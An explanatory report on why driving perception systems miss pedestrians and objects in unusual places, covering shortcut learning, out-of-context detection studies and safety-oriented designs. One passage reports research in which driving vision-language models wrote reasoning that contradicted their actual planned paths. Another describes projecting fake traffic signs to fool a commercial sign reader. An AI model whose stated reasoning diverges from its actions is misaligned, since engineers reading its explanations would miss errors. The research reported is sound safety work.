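Double counting context is easy to overlook because the detector usually passes on a single score, which doesn't show how much came from the object and how much from its surroundings. The team building the next stage therefore can't tell whether the score already includes context. The NTSB did not identify double counting as a cause of the Tempe crash, and recall notices contain too little detail to show whether it occurred. For now, this risk is inferred from the design of these systems rather than from any documented collision.

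### What if the context replaces the object?

A single network trained from sensors to steering can, in principle, avoid double counting, because training adjusts all the steps together. But it can have a different problem called shortcut learning, in which it relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not determine it.

Suppose nearly every pedestrian in the training data is on a sidewalk or a crosswalk. A network can then reduce its errors by learning either what people look like or what usually surrounds them. Both methods score well on test data from the same streets, and the difference appears only when someone walks away from sidewalks and crosswalks. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes the typical symptom, in which a network gives different answers for the same object in different surroundings. It also warns that shortcuts persist when the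 collected data share a bias such as similar backgrounds. More recordings of the same kind are therefore unlikely to help.

A shortcut is worse than a strong prior. In the Bayes example, enough evidence would overcome even the prior of 1 in 500,000. But a network that has learned to recognise sidewalks instead of people may never extract that evidence, so even a clear view of a pedestrian may not help much.

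*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many seemingly separate failures of neural networks are symptoms of shortcut learning, and that it may also affect animals and people. The idea is useful, but it can be applied to misses that have other causes. A pedestrian missed in the dark, for example, may simply have been too faint to see. To show that a shortcut caused the miss, a researcher has to keep the object the same and change its surroundings.

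Models that make driving decisions can also learn shortcuts. Developers train many end-to-end models to imitate recorded human driving, and for most of a journey the driver carries on as before. The car's speed and recent path therefore predict its next few seconds of motion well, even without any view of the road. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes models that rely on these cues to "drive by inertia" and fail badly in rare situations, when the car needs to depart from its recent motion. Researchers call the broader problem causal confusion, because the model relies on things that accompany a driver's decision instead of the things that caused it. *CausalVAD* (2026) treats shortcut learning as a typical form of causal confusion.

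### Does reasoning in words help?

Some developers have tried to address this with vision-language models, which process images and text together. A driving model of this kind can describe the scene, reason about it in words and then produce a path. If the path really depended on the reasoning, the model would be less likely to continue its current motion regardless of the scene, and engineers could read why it had braked.

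Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether it does. They trained several models on about 50,000 samples of real driving and removed different inputs. The models normally received camera images and text giving the car's current motion, recent path and route. The scores below are for three-second plans, out of 100. The open-loop score compares the plan with what the human driver did. In the closed-loop test, the plan moves a simulated car while other road users repeat their recorded movements.

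| Inputs and training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text about motion and route, written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Text about motion and route only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and written reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The model with no camera input planned as well as the one with every input. When the researchers showed pictures of a contradictory scene to the model that normally used images, its scores hardly changed. They also reversed the sideways direction of the car's recent path in the text. In every case they inspected, the model's written reasoning still correctly supported the original turn while its planned path went the other way, so an engineer who read only the reasoning would have missed the error.

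These results reflect weaknesses in the test as much as in the models. A car without cameras can score over 92, so the test must contain few situations in which continuing as before is a serious mistake. The main models were also small, with about seven billion parameters, and are old by late-2026 standards. The researchers did not test the software in any commercial robotaxi. But the experiment shows that a high planning score on ordinary driving is not evidence that a system would notice a pedestrian in an unusual place.

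*DriveAction* (2025), a benchmark in which models answer questions about what a driver should do, for instance at traffic lights or road markings, provides some evidence on the other side. Every model was most accurate with both visual and language information and least accurate with neither. The two findings are compatible because a model cannot work out the colour of a traffic light from the car's speed, so it has to use the image, but it may ignore the image when the car's recent motion is enough to produce a good path.

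Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested whether a model's driving decisions depend on the hazard itself. In videos of the moments before crashes, they hid either the object that caused the crash, an irrelevant object or part of the background, and measured how often the model changed its decision to stop, slow down or keep going. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause was hidden, but most of the models changed theirs about equally often whatever was hidden. One did so in 45.7 per cent of cases when the cause was hidden, 45.7 per cent when an irrelevant object was hidden and 45.8 per cent when only background was hidden. A few models were slightly more sensitive to the cause. All five were small open models, so larger ones may do better.

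Oh and Lee also examined counterfactual reasoning, in which a model learns to explain what would have prevented the crash before it chooses an action. For the same model, this training raised the share of cases in which it correctly chose to stop from 21.7 to 45.7 per cent. But it also raised the share of ordinary, accident-free videos in which the model chose to stop or slow down from 25 to 69 per cent. The model was still no more sensitive to the cause of a crash than to irrelevant objects, so in terms of the Bayes example, the training had lowered the threshold for braking without improving the evidence.

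*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, argues that plausible explanations are not enough and that developers must show that reasoning in language leads to better paths and decisions in rare situations. Other researchers emphasize the images more. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look*, train a driving model with visual prompts that follow the paths the car could feasibly take. This ties its plans more closely to the road ahead, but it also introduces a new expectation about where to look. A fair test of the method would have to include hazards that start outside those paths, such as a child about to run out from between parked cars.

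## How much worse do detectors perform when objects are out of place?

Vision models usually get worse at recognising a familiar object when it is out of context, meaning in a scene or position where it does not normally occur. The measured loss ranges from almost nothing to about 40 percentage points, depending on how large the object looks, how heavily the model uses the surroundings, and how the researchers made the picture. Most of the experiments use still images of household objects and animals, and few test a pedestrian in a traffic lane.

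### An elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant from one photograph into a photograph of a living room and moved it around the picture. They tested one of the strongest detectors of the time, which had learned to recognise both elephants and furniture from COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The detector missed the elephant completely at several positions and labelled it a chair at one. Adding the elephant also changed the results for objects it did not touch. The detector no longer found a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

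To measure these side effects, the researchers moved pasted objects across 29 photographs and counted the positions at which the detector's results for the original objects changed. By a fairly loose criterion, this happened at 20.6 per cent of positions, much of it because the pasted object covered another object. When it covered nothing, the figure was 4.5 per cent. These percentages are only for the original objects. The researchers did not report how often detectors missed the pasted object itself, so the elephant example shows that such misses happen but not that they are common.

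Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect the main cause is feature interference. A detector summarises a rectangular area around each object, and that rectangle also contains background. In one photograph, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle did not change the label. Blacking out the background inside the rectangle as well changed it to "cat". Then filling the area outside the rectangle with random noise changed it to "dog".

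### Did the pasted edges cause the errors?

A pasted elephant has an unnaturally sharp outline, and often the wrong lighting and size. The network's training images may have contained no such edges, which the researchers list as a possible cause of the detection failures. If the edges did cause them, the experiment would be poor evidence of how well a detector finds a pedestrian who really is in the road.

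One way to measure the effect of context is to paste the same object into two scenes, one where it fits and one where it doesn't. Both images have artificial edges, so comparing accuracy between them better isolates the effect of context. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) created a set of such images in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, and Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested several networks on it in *When Pigs Fly*. Each network received the object's position and only had to name the object, so the test measured classification, not detection.

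The table gives the percentage of objects named correctly by Faster R-CNN, a standard detector of the period, and by DenseNet, a network that received only the cropped object.

| Object size in pixels | Faster R-CNN: original photo | Pasted, fitting scene | Pasted, wrong scene | DenseNet: original photo | Pasted, fitting scene | Pasted, wrong scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–32 | 24.9 | 10.9 | 5.9 | 13.1 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
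| 56–72 | 44.3 | 27.3 | 20.1 | 45.4 | 42.3 | 39.7 |
| 112–144 | 65.1 | 53.2 | 39.0 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 55.4 |
| 224–288 | 71.5 | 64.3 | 55.0 | 74.9 | 67.2 | 63.5 |

The objection about edges is partly right. When objects of 56 to 72 pixels were pasted into a fitting scene, the detector lost 17 points, and it lost only 7 more when the scene was wrong. Comparing only the original photographs with the wrong scenes would have made all 24 points look like an effect of context. Changing from a fitting scene to a wrong one lowered performance by 5 to 14 points across all object sizes. But DenseNet, which received almost no context, also lost up to 7 points in the wrong scenes, so the few background pixels left around the object may explain part of that difference.

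Bomatter and colleagues also built a network, CRTNet, that combines the object with its surroundings. For objects of 56 to 72 pixels, its accuracy fell from 81 per cent in scenes where they belonged to 41 per cent in scenes where they didn't. The accuracy of people who saw the pictures for a fifth of a second fell from 49 to 22 per cent. CRTNet's drop of 40 points was far larger than the ordinary detector's, but it correctly identified twice as many misplaced objects as that detector did. It also did about as well on them as DenseNet, which can't use context, and much better on the original photographs (78 against 45 per cent). A large drop therefore doesn't prove that using context was a mistake. Safety depends on how many misplaced hazards a system misses, and a system can have a small drop simply because it performs poorly everywhere.

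Context helps most when the object is small. Zhang and colleagues found that full surroundings made people 4.7 times as accurate with the smallest objects, but only 1.1 times as accurate with the largest. On the road, objects that look small are usually far away. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 1.7-metre-tall person at 90 metres, the distance in the opening example, is about 38 pixels tall (2,000 × 1.7 ÷ 90). Detectors are therefore likely to depend most on context while the car still has time to stop.

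Computer-generated images avoid pasted edges. Bomatter and colleagues rendered 15,773 images of household objects in virtual apartments. They lifted some objects 25 centimetres into the air, enlarged others, and put others in unlikely places, such as a microwave in a bathroom. Each change made CRTNet less accurate. When the objects were small, each kind of misleading context reduced its accuracy more than removing the context by replacing the whole background with grey or random noise.

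Real photographs of odd scenes, such as a dog riding a bicycle, are the most natural check. CRTNet was only slightly less accurate on a set of these than on ordinary photographs. That is reassuring, though people who publish such pictures probably choose ones where the odd thing is easy to see. Borji's *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* reports a larger effect with photographs of objects in everyday situations. Networks performed around 20 to 30 per cent better when given only the area around the object instead of the whole scene. Cropping also makes the object larger and removes other things the network could name, so it is unclear how much of that gain is due to context.

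### Streets without cars and animals in new places

Researchers can also leave the object unchanged and alter its surroundings. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, used software to erase one object at a time from photographs. They compared a picture with the target object erased to pictures that still contained the target but had another object that usually appears with it erased. In 34 per cent of cases, the classifier gave the target a higher score in the picture without it than in at least one of the pictures that contained it. For computer mice, this happened more than 90 per cent of the time, although the classifier was very good at recognising mice in ordinary tests. In one picture, the score for "keyboard" was 4.67 with the keyboard erased and 1.99 with the keyboard present and the monitors erased.

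The same researchers tested a segmentation network. Erasing a car noticeably changed how well the network marked out the road in 21 per cent of pictures and the sidewalk in 22 per cent. The network had apparently learned to use cars to distinguish the road from the sidewalk.

A comparison of unedited photographs supports this. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the network scored 0.86 for road and 0.67 for sidewalk in pictures with cars, but 0.68 and 0.40 in pictures without them. Editing can't explain that gap, but streets without cars may be harder for other reasons, such as missing lane markings. After Shetty and colleagues retrained the network on pictures with objects erased, it scored only 0.72 and 0.46 on the car-free pictures. Either the retraining removed only part of the network's dependence on cars, or much of the gap had another cause.

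*Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) describes a similar dependence in the other direction. Suppressing a network's features for the road removed much more information about vehicles than suppressing its features for the sky, especially for small vehicles. This fits the idea that detectors use the road to find cars. But the road touches the vehicles in the image and the sky usually doesn't, so suppressing the road features may have damaged the vehicles' own outlines.

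Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used unedited images from camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. They trained networks on images from ten places in the American Southwest, then tested them on other images from those places and from nine new places. The new places had the same kinds of animals but different backgrounds, cameras and lighting. The detection scores below are for one of two similar detectors.

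| Test | Familiar places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error, whole image (lower is better) | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Classification error, cropped animal (lower is better) | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Detection score, single image (higher is better) | 77.1 | 70.2 |
| Detection score, short burst of images (higher is better) | 84.8 | 84.1 |

Performance fell much more for identifying animals than for detecting them. Classification error more than doubled at new places even when the network received only the cropped animal, so lighting, camera type and viewing angle probably mattered as well as the background. Using all the images from the ten training places instead of half raised accuracy on cropped animals at new places only from 83.0 to 83.4 per cent.

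This problem persists in models newer than the 2018 networks. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a model for detecting British mammals, notes that such models tend to "learn the cameras as much as the animals". *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a wildlife benchmark from Japan, still treats the loss of accuracy at new locations as a central challenge. The nearest equivalent for a robotaxi company is starting service in a new city with software trained elsewhere.

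### What the large collections measure

Newer collections of misplaced objects are much bigger, but they mostly don't measure how much worse detectors perform on such objects. Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, built a dataset called COCO-OOC by pasting objects into photographs to make 106,036 images. They put animals indoors and kitchen appliances outdoors, or enlarged an object to two to five times its usual size. The benchmark scores how well software flags the object that does not belong, not how often an ordinary detector misses it. The researchers' own program scored 0.98 out of 1 when given the correct position and label of every object, but 0.77 when it had to find the objects itself.

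Their results for naming objects bear more directly on driving. Without its explicit context component, the program correctly named 77 per cent of ordinary objects and 69 per cent of misplaced ones. With that component, the figures were 98 and 30 per cent. The researchers wanted low accuracy on misplaced objects, because their program treats a disagreement between the label based on context and the one based on appearance as a sign that something is out of place. A car that relied on the context label alone would recognise ordinary traffic extremely well but mislabel most misplaced objects.

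*Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (Yang, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to replace one object in each of 97,722 photographs. The collection is a poor basis for estimating how often detectors miss objects, because the researchers kept a picture only if a detector had found the new object. In a preliminary trial on 1,000 pictures, four detectors found between 39 and 68 per cent of the new objects that people could see. Those figures combine objects that suited their scenes with objects that did not, and the generator had drawn some of the new objects badly.

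The project also tested whether vision-language models can tell if an object belongs in a scene. When three large models gave the same answer, it matched a human's in 95 per cent of 1,000 sampled pictures. Before the researchers trained it for the task, a much smaller model classed only 48 per cent of objects in unedited photographs as belonging where they were. In both cases, the object was named in the prompt. A model that can explain why a pedestrian is in an odd place when asked about her might still fail to detect her unprompted.

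### Unusual objects on ordinary roads

Most road benchmarks test unusual objects. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) introduced Road Anomaly, a set of 60 photographs of things such as animals, rocks and lost tyres on or near roads. Lost and Found shows toys and other small items on real streets. *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes StreetHazards, which has 1,500 simulated test images with 250 strange objects, and BDD-Anomaly, which makes ordinary objects count as unusual by removing every motorcycle, bicycle and train from the training data. SegmentMeIfYouCan, CODA and the 2025 lidar benchmark Spotting the Unexpected also test unusual objects.

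A good score on these benchmarks may not mean that software will flag a pedestrian crossing midblock, who is a familiar object in an unusual place. Software can score well by flagging whatever looks unlike the types of object it knows, but she looks like any other pedestrian, so her appearance would not trigger a flag.

In the benchmarks, recent detectors are much better than older ones at finding obstacles in general. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors that search an image for whatever a text prompt describes, using 179 images from Lost and Found, each with one fairly large labelled obstacle. Faster R-CNN, the older detector, found 37 of the obstacles. Grounding DINO, a newer one, found 154 with the prompt "object" and 167 with a prompt that also mentioned animals and people.

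Grounding DINO also produced 1,888 false alarms with the first prompt and 2,540 with the second. Many of these were probably real objects, such as parked cars, that the benchmark does not label as obstacles. The dependence on wording is a clearer weakness. Another detector, YOLO-World, found 133 obstacles with the prompt "object on the street" but only 9 with "obstacle on the street".

The researchers then used an image generator to paint strange objects into the same scenes, and found that an object's position affected detection more than its type. When they painted many different objects at one position, the detectors tended to miss nearly all of them or nearly none. To separate the effect of position from that of the scene, they painted objects at about 2,000 random positions on the road in each of several scenes. Grounding DINO had blind spots, areas of the image where it repeatedly missed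 whatever was there. The blind spots remained when every painted object was a robot.

This experiment tests the effect of location with fairly recent models, but every object was on the road, so it doesn't compare usual places with unusual ones. The blind spots also moved when Mütze and colleagues changed the scene, the prompt or the model. A learned expectation about where obstacles belong should be more consistent. The blind spots may instead be places where the generated objects were less convincing or stood out less from the road.

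### Few tests put pedestrians in unusual places

A direct test would show a detector the same pedestrian on a sidewalk, on a crosswalk, midblock and on a motorway, with the same distance, pose and lighting each time. Few published experiments come close to this.

The closest studies change several things at once. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2017) introduced 951 images, mostly from web searches, of people tripping, children running on the road, and other unusual or dangerous behaviour. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) includes people falling over in orchards and mannequins lying between the rows of trees. Both contain poses that ordinary pedestrian datasets mostly lack, so neither isolates the effect of place. *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains* (2021) uses American driving images that include highways as well as city streets. A person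 on a highway is probably also farther away, in different light and among faster vehicles, so a difference in detection between the two settings would have several possible causes.

A pedestrian's pose alone can considerably change how often detectors miss them. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that pedestrian detectors missed people more often when they were side-on to the camera than when they faced towards or away from it. People crossing a road are usually side-on to approaching cars, as Elaine Herzberg was in Tempe, so they are harder to detect wherever they cross. The detectors also missed more people whose legs were together, a common stance for someone waiting at a crossing. Differences in pose could therefore skew a comparison between crosswalks and midblock roads in either direction.

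The evidence that detectors miss pedestrians because of where the pedestrians are is thus mostly indirect. Location likely has some effect, since networks lose accuracy with many other kinds of misplaced object, and the effect is probably largest for small, distant pedestrians. But a percentage for misplaced keyboards or microwaves can't be reliably converted into a miss rate for people crossing midblock.

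### Errors from too little context

Detectors that ignore the surroundings also make errors, usually false alarms. *bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on device that reads road signs and warns the driver but does not steer or brake. The researchers projected traffic signs onto the leaves of a tree and drove towards it at about 25 km/h on a closed road. The device identified the projections as real signs, and it did the same with signs in the wrong colours. When the researchers changed a winning number in a lottery advertisement from 35 to 30 and stuck it to the back of a car, the device read the number as a speed limit.

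Nassi and colleagues conclude that the device recognises signs by shape alone, and that many modern detectors ignore context. The first conclusion is plausible, though it rests on one device. The second is too broad, because many networks' outputs change when the background changes. A road sign's bold, standard shape is strong evidence by itself, so a network gains little from learning what surrounds it. The same network could depend heavily on the surroundings to detect a faint figure at the roadside.

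These errors can occur without an attacker. Nassi and colleagues describe a Tesla that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed to a stop, and they show a detector labelling people in a bus advertisement as pedestrians. Context should help software recognize that a person pictured on a bus won't step into the road, but software that learned to discount every person who appears against the side of a bus would be dangerous at bus stops.

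### From photographs to a moving car

The Mobileye device was the only commercial driving system tested in these experiments, and most of the networks date from 2018 to 2021. The exact percentages are therefore a weak guide to how a robotaxi performs in 2026. A robotaxi also has advantages over a network that is given a single photograph.

A moving car records many images every second, so it will often get a second chance at an object it has missed. In the living-room experiment, the detector often missed the elephant at one position and found it at another. The camera-trap results also support this, since a burst of images nearly removed the loss in detection at new places. But those bursts lasted up to about five seconds, longer than the car in the opening example had to start braking, and images taken closer together add less new evidence.

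Unstable results also do more harm in a car than in a photograph, because the software can lose an object's tracking history when the label changes, as it did in Tempe. Benchmarks built from single images can't measure this. *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval* (2022) provides 20 real video sequences of a vehicle approaching objects on the street, so researchers can test tracking as well as detection. But the sequences start 20 metres from the object, and a car travelling at 40 miles per hour needs about 23 metres to stop, so they are of little use for testing whether software notices an obstacle early enough at that speed.

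Lidar makes a larger difference because it measures the position of a surface whatever object it belongs to. A person in an unexpected place reflects laser pulses as well as one on a crosswalk, so the photographic experiments probably exaggerate how often a car with lidar would fail to detect that person at all. The experiments are more relevant to labelling, which failed in Tempe even though the lidar had detected Herzberg. Networks also learn to label lidar points from recorded driving, and a distant pedestrian may produce only a few points, much like a small object in a photograph.

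Still photographs reveal little about radar, because rules such as Ford's for stationary vehicles depend on motion. Results from photographs apply most directly to systems that rely on cameras alone, such as Tesla's.

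## How can a system be designed to avoid hazards it did not expect?

Lidar can locate an object before software has identified it. A car can be designed to stop based on that detection alone, so that a wrong label or an unusual location matters less. Other approaches change how the software forecasts movement, how developers train it, or what the car does when the software's output is uncertain. Most of these approaches have drawbacks, usually needless braking or some loss of accuracy in ordinary traffic.

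### Braking for an object without a name

An occupancy grid divides the space around a vehicle into small cells. *OA-MPPI* (2026), a paper on drone flight, describes a common way to fill one in. Each laser pulse that hits something raises the odds that the cell where it ended is occupied, and lowers those odds for the cells it crossed. A cell that no pulse has reached stays unknown. In the grid below, the car is at the bottom, driving upwards. The cells are far larger than real ones, to keep the grid short.

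| Distance ahead | Left of the path | Car's path | Right of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40 m | Free | Unknown | Free |
| 20–30 m | Free | Occupied | Free |
| 10–20 m | Free | Free | Occupied |
| 0–10 m | Free | Free | Free |

At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 17 metres to stop, including a delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes take effect. If the object in its path is 20 metres away, it has to brake within the next 3 metres or steer around it. The car doesn't need to brake for the object on the right, because it will not drive through that cell. Neither decision depends on whether a cell contains a pedestrian, a fridge or an overturned lorry.

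A system can also calculate the probability that a space is occupied without assuming that obstacles are more likely in some places than others. Suppose every cell in its map starts at even odds of being occupied, and a laser return is four times as likely from an occupied cell as from an empty one. Three returns then raise the odds to 64 to 1, a probability of 0.98, whether the cell is at a crosswalk or midblock.

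This method needs enough sensor returns, and a distant pedestrian may produce only a few. It also makes the car brake for plastic bags and clouds of steam unless something filters them out. Waymo's damage score presumably does this filtering, and a low score allowed a robotaxi to hit a utility pole in Phoenix. A grid also doesn't help with a hazard that occupies no cell. For example, the gap between two cones is free space, even when it leads into a closed lane.

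An occupied-cell rule would also have acted too late in Tempe. The lidar first placed Elaine Herzberg partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, but under Uber's braking limits the car had to start braking at about 2.1 seconds. Braking at 1.5 seconds would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to about 30.

Cars without lidar can estimate occupancy from camera images with a neural network, but the network learns from recorded driving, so it can reintroduce expectations about what appears where. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* that existing networks concentrate on familiar scenes and may overlook unfamiliar objects. Their own system for flagging such objects is too unreliable to control the brakes. Given one cell with an unknown object and one ordinary cell, it would rank the unknown one as stranger about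 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Class-agnostic detection looks for whole objects without labelling them. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) points out that a detector with a fixed list of labels may miss an object that is not on the list or confidently mislabel it. Removing the labels from an existing lidar detector doesn't work well, according to *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025). Such a detector has probably learned to treat everything unlabelled in its training data as background. The paper's system instead learns from outlines that Segment Anything, a large image model, draws around objects without labelling them. Class-agnostic detection could also help with familiar objects, such as a pedestrian crossing midblock, because the car could brake for her before settling on a label.

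### Forecasts that keep a crossing open

A crossing pedestrian is a hazard before she reaches the car's path, so the software also has to predict her movement. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object. Newer systems can still lose track of people. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) states that, in rare cases, a stationary or very slow vehicle from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off.

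A safer rule would keep the person in the software's record until the sensors confirm that the space is empty, but the car would then sometimes wait for someone who has already left.

The software should also keep considering more than one forecast of what another road user will do. In another Zoox recall, which NHTSA published in 2025, a vehicle edged out of a driveway and then stopped. When the Zoox car was traveling at over 40 miles per hour, its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would keep going, plan its path accordingly and respond too late. Always assuming that everyone will cross would fix the error made by Uber's software, which wrongly predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's lane, but it would not fix Zoox's error of predicting that a stopped vehicle would enter the lane.

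A simple way to keep the system considering that a person might cross is to give everyone near the road a minimum probability of crossing, such as 0.02. But if only 1 in 1,000 people on a sidewalk steps into the road, this minimum overstates the risk twentyfold. A planner that reacts to any conflict with a probability above 0.01, as in the earlier Bayes example, would then slow for everyone on the sidewalk.

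Planners can limit this braking with reachable sets. A reachable set contains every position a road user could get to within a given time, subject to limits such as a maximum speed. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier planners that follow the intended path only while the car has a fallback that avoids every position others could reach. Such a car can wait to brake until further delay would remove its last safe option, instead of braking as soon as someone could cross its path.

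A simplified calculation shows what this demands. A pedestrian stands a distance g from the car's path and can step straight into it at speed u. The car travels at speed v, brakes at a, and has a delay of τ before braking. Once it is closer than its stopping distance, vτ + v² ÷ 2a, it can't stop in time. At a steady speed it covers that distance in τ + v ÷ 2a, so it is safe only if she needs at least that long to reach the path:

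v ≤ 2a × (g ÷ u − τ)

With braking at 7 m/s², a delay of 0.3 seconds and a pedestrian who could move at 2 m/s, the limits are:

| Pedestrian's distance from the car's path | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 6 mph |
| 2 m | 22 mph |
| 3 m | 38 mph |

People often stand within a metre or two of traffic, so a car that followed this rule strictly would crawl past bus stops. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) describes a similar problem at a crossing, where an overly large reachable set keeps two automated vehicles from proceeding. Its method shrinks the set using recordings of pedestrians who were behaving in the same way. If the recordings showed that someone standing still needs a full second to cover the first metre, the limit in the top row would rise from 6 to 22 miles per hour. The guarantee is only as reliable as the recordings, which may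 contain few people who suddenly run into the road.

Even a set described as worst-case can exclude the unexpected movements it is meant to cover. *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023) calculates reachable sets on the "somewhat strict" assumption that pedestrians "are rational and abide by the road code". Herzberg would have fallen outside such a set. Anyone relying on a worst-case planner therefore needs to know which movements it rules out.

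Hidden pedestrians make the trade-off harder. If a child could run at 3.5 m/s from behind a parked van 2 metres from the car's path, the formula limits the car to about 8 mph. The robotaxi in Santa Monica was travelling at 17 mph, though nobody has published the distances needed to apply the formula to that crash. *Don't double it* (2026) warns that planning for the highest possible risk from hidden road users can cause deadlocks in dense traffic and can create danger by making the car unpredictable. It proposes forecasting fewer, better-supported hidden road users. That reduces needless braking, but the forecast may leave out a child in an unlikely hiding place.

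### Training the network on unusual places

Developers can also try to weaken a network's expectations about where objects appear. One way is to cut objects out of photographs and paste them into other scenes, so that the network sees them in many settings. In *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018) trained a separate detector for each of 20 kinds of object on 1,464 images, then tested the detectors on 4,952 ordinary photographs. The table gives average precision out of 100.

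| Training images | All 20 kinds | Boats | Tables | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pasting | 58.0 | 47.8 | 61.0 | 48.8 |
| Objects pasted at random | 56.9 | 41.9 | 45.3 | 55.1 |
| Objects pasted where they fit | 62.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Random pasting slightly lowered the average score and greatly lowered the score for tables. The score for birds rose, perhaps because birds already appeared in varied settings. When every boat in the training data was misplaced, the score for boats fell to 20.9. Pasted edges were probably not the main cause of the lower scores, because enlarging objects and pasting them back in their original places did not lower the average. *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding*, a later paper by the same researchers, also found that random pasting hurts performance.

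The test photographs mostly showed objects in their usual places. The experiment therefore measured how much random pasting reduced accuracy in ordinary scenes, but not whether it helped the network detect objects in unusual places, such as a boat on a motorway. Pasting objects where they fit gave the best scores, but it also gives the network more examples of objects in their usual places. A developer who chose between the two methods by ordinary accuracy might make the network rely more on an object's usual surroundings to detect it.

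Another approach changes the training loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. In *Towards Domain Generalization in Object Detection*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) aim to keep the network from relying on associations such as the one between "person" and sidewalks. Their method weights some parts of the training images more heavily than others so that the network's features vary more independently of one another. A person in the road might then count for more than a person on a sidewalk.

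Researchers trained a detector on pictures that mostly did not show traffic and tested it on European street images. Their method reduced the miss rate for all pedestrians from 52.4 to 49.9 per cent, but the rate for heavily hidden pedestrians rose from 70.4 to 71.4 per cent. They did not report separate results for people on the road and on the sidewalk, so the overall gain may have had little to do with sidewalks.

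Synthetic images can supply scenes that are too rare or dangerous to record. *Expecting the Unexpected* used a game engine to place 20 animated figures, including cyclists and skateboarders, in random positions and poses. It then trained a second network to tell these images from real ones and kept the synthetic images that the network rated most likely to be real. The table shows how many unusual pedestrians the detector missed when allowed one false alarm per ten images.

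| Training images | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 83.5% |
| Real unusual pedestrians only | 72.4% |
| Synthetic, then real | 48.5% |
| Same, with extra training on the most realistic synthetic images | 42.5% |

The same network missed 58.8 per cent after training on Caltech, a standard set of street images. Synthetic pictures were therefore a poor substitute for real ones, but adding them to about 500 real pictures helped a great deal. The final detector did worse on ordinary Caltech images, where the researchers called its results "lackluster". A developer would need to include ordinary traffic in the training images and test the detector on both ordinary and unusual scenes.

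Training on more varied photographs can improve pedestrian detection even on ordinary streets. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020) trained a detector on CrowdHuman, a collection of web photographs with about 340,000 people, and compared it with detectors trained on street images. Caltech, a street-image dataset, has only 1,273 different people. The miss rates below are averages over a range of false-alarm rates. "Small" pedestrians are 50 to 75 pixels tall.

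| Training images | Test images | Miss rate, mostly visible people | Miss rate, small people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Caltech | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| CrowdHuman | Caltech | 3.4% | 11.2% |
| CityPersons | CityPersons | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| CrowdHuman | CityPersons | 15.1% | 21.4% |
| EuroCity Persons | CityPersons | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| CrowdHuman, then EuroCity Persons | CityPersons | 10.3% | 12.6% |

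Training on web photographs nearly halved a pedestrian detector's miss rate on Caltech, a set of street images, although none of the photographs came from those streets. On CityPersons, a more varied set, the photographs helped only when the detector was then trained on other street images. In both cases the detector missed a larger share of small pedestrians, who are mostly far away and whom the car needs to detect early. The overall improvement is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

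### A second channel that can brake by itself

The main software will sometimes miss a hazard, however well a developer trains it. An independent braking system can detect obstacles and stop the car. Volvo's automatic braking could have done this in Tempe if Uber had left it on.

Pan and colleagues describe a recent design for a research vehicle in Munich. The channel has its own low-mounted lidar and a small computer, and works as follows:

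- The main software sends its planned path.
- The channel calculates the strip of road that the whole body of the car will sweep, including the outer corners on a bend.
- It discards lidar points outside the strip and groups the rest into objects, without naming them.
- If a newly detected object is within stopping distance for two scans in a row, the channel brakes. It brakes after one scan if the object is already close and blocks enough of the strip.

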